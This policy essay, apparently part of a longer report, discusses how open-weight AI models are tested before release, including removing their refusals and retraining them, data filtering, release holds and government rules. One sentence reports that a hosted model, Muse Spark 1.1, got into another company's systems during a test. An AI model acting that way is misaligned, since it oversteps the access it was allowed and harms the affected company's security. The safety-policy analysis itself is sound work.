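Testing a model only as released can miss much of the danger, as the FAR.AI tests of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 showed. Toh and Jain (2026) make the general point in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a model may pass an evaluation that models derived from it would fail, and that nobody checks those derived models before people use them.

Few developers publish such tests. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evaluations of 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. Writing for RAND, an American research organisation, they argue that most existing tests were designed for hosted models and miss the risks that come with open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches that account for those risks. Only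 one of the 37 families met all four criteria, PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

This agrees with the earlier count by Casper and colleagues, who found a removal test for one of ten families. Stephen Casper worked on both reviews, so they are not independent, and both are limited to what developers disclose. Even so, 36 failures out of 37 is too many to attribute to a few careless companies.

One obstacle is that retraining a model to test its safeguards takes a lot of computing power, as Casper and colleagues note. A test that needs less computing power would remove the model's refusals and then repeat the ordinary capability tests. This would miss capabilities an attacker could add by training the model on specialist data, but it would still be a large improvement on testing only the released version.

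Outside advice can improve a developer's tests of its own model, as advice from METR (2025) did for gpt-oss, but the developer still decides how demanding those tests are. Results are more convincing when the developer makes the modified version of the model and an outside body measures what it can do.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that removing its refusals exposes less. In principle, it is the most attractive safeguard for open weights because it still works on copies the developer no longer controls.

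Results from filtering training data are mixed so far. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, as well as OpenAI's discouraging result with gpt-oss. They suggest that the details of the filter matter, but developers seldom report how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell why some attempts worked and others didn't. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to have more lasting effects than filtering out a narrow topic or examples of bad behaviour, such as abusive language.

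One filter for training data used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also threw out many harmless documents. Timing is a larger problem than computing power, because a developer may not learn that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, when the only full remedy is to start again.

Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology because the same knowledge helps people attack and defend software, and nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate the two. Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful experiment, but it needs an outside test that includes retraining the model on hacking material. If a modest amount of retraining restores the ability, the filter provides very little protection. For now, the evidence supports using filtering in addition to removal tests, which are needed to find out whether the filtering worked.

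### Making the release depend on the results

These practices can prevent a dangerous release only if a bad result can stop it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends that developers publish weights only when credible evidence shows they can keep the risks under control. The paper found no common standard for that decision, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

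Toh and Jain propose sorting AI systems into three tiers using four indicators: capability, independence from human control, the consequences of failure, and intended use and demonstrated safety. A system goes into the highest tier that any indicator supports, so a model with ordinary abilities in most fields but very strong hacking skills could fall into the top tier. Under their proposal, developers may publish the weights of systems in the lowest tier and some of those in the middle. Systems in the top tier are available only through controlled access, to organisations that have identified themselves and accepted monitoring.

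The scheme describes what a conditional decision requires but not the thresholds, which need to be set before testing begins. The governments that tested Kimi K3 had not said what score would be too high, and OpenAI kept its biology thresholds for gpt-oss secret. Without a published threshold, a developer can treat almost any result as acceptable. Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers, which would also prevent developers from grading their own models.

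Logic supports this practice more than experience does, as the record contains no clear example of outside results stopping an open-weight developer. People also disagree about how much evidence should be needed. Toh and Jain note that in 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. The agency recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The attacks of autumn 2026 strengthen the case for action, although investigators have not established how many depended on downloaded weights.

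### What governments require before release

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess whether their models could cause large-scale harm. The law also covers foreign developers that offer such models in the EU, and publishing the weights does not exempt them.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Charnock and colleagues report that it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what kind. According to a passage quoted by miclchen, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most tests of serious risks. That would have been enough for CAISI's work on GLM-5.2, but the code does not require developers to make the results public before the weights.

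Toh and Jain give the EU's threshold for the most advanced models as 10²⁵ calculations during training. A common rule of thumb estimates that number as

6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a large model. The European rules therefore probably apply to models like this one, but they may be hard to enforce against a company in Beijing.

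California's frontier AI law, as signed in September 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach it by the same rule of thumb. The estimate leaves out later training, which can add a lot of compute, but many strong open-weight models may still fall below the threshold. Developers above it must publish a report by the time they release a model. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law does not require outside testing or a waiting period.

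New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Neither state exempts foreign developers, but a state would struggle to penalise a company with no American business.

US federal policy places fewer demands on open-weight developers than on hosted ones. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary system for working with developers before they release advanced models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). Tom's Hardware reports in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that the government's review lasts 30 days and covers only models above a classified threshold. The order does not authorise compulsory licences.

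Officials showed the resulting framework to companies on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models and that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. The next day, Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were considering including open models. A further executive order and an agreement with industry followed on 29 September. Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) describes the administration as preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The White House had not published the framework's text by 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed which models it covers as an unanswered question.

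The exclusion produces odd results. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of two Meta models. Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, got into another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which would have exempted it from the review. The exclusion also appears to cover Chinese open-weight models, which many American companies use.

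China's own rules do not close the gap. Özcan and colleagues found that, as of July 2025, China's measures on generative AI applied to both open and closed models but dealt mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing for dangerous abilities. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so a rule that applies only in the US or Europe misses many of the models it is meant to cover.

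MacCarthy thinks the United States could still have some influence by requiring safety tests for AI sold there. It could also order American hosting sites and cloud companies to drop models that fail. Critics reply that once the weights are released, people abroad will share them within minutes. How strong each argument is depends on the model. Small stripped copies are easy to move between sites, as the Hugging Face record shows. Kimi K3 needs a large group of processors, so a ban on hosting it would stop many more of its potential users.

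### The case against holds

Researchers depend on open weights. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the models named in scientific papers that used AI language models in 2026. Of the papers using a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one, and of those using several families, 87.2% included at least one. Overall, about 72% of the papers used at least one open-weight model. Hosted access can't replace open weights for all of this work. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that most studies that retrained a model or examined its internals needed the weights.

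This is a strong argument against withholding weights permanently, but a weaker one against waiting four weeks. Researchers can keep working with earlier models in the meantime, and most scientific projects last much longer than a month. Safety researchers who need the newest model could receive it early, along with the evaluators.

Defenders also lose time. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 200 companies and organisations signed, argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. It acknowledges that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse" but opposes banning open weights. Hugging Face benefited from open weights when it used GLM-5.2 during a break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, a claim that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls overstated,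 according to The Next Web.

Giving defenders early access would meet part of this objection, but only for the defenders the developer selects. The letter's other arguments are mostly about bans and "premature restrictions". The letter also praises thorough testing, which a short hold makes possible. Many signatories sell, host or build on open-weight models and would lose money from restrictions.

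Holds may also favour large companies. A developer needs computing power to run a hosted service while it waits, and even Moonshot ran short within days of launching Kimi K3. A university or a small company might have to pay for a service it never wanted to offer. Secret rules make this worse. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the White House framework while open-source developers were largely left out. Publishing the rules and applying holds only to models above a capability threshold would both help. A small developer could also send its weights to evaluators without running a public service.

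Delaying a release hurts even a large developer in a fast market. If open-weight models are three months behind the best hosted ones, a 41-day hold would lengthen that lag by almost half. The developer might lose customers to a rival that releases immediately, and the public would be little safer if the rival's model were just as dangerous.

The most difficult objection to a hold is that it achieves little when similar weights are already available. OpenAI used a version of this argument for gpt-oss. The argument is sound for a single release, provided the developer has tested the other models as thoroughly as its own, because a criminal who can already download an equally capable model gains almost nothing from a second one.

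Shevlane and Dafoe reject a related argument, that a developer may as well publish because someone else soon will. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, each developer can use the others to justify its own release, and the most dangerous model available gets steadily more capable although no one decided that it should.

This is the right question for a government or an industry agreement, which can bind many developers at once. It is harder on a company acting alone, which bears the full burden of waiting while a competitor can cancel the benefit by releasing a similar model. Z.AI created a small version of this problem among its own models when it held back GLM-5.3 but released GLM-5.3-Flash.
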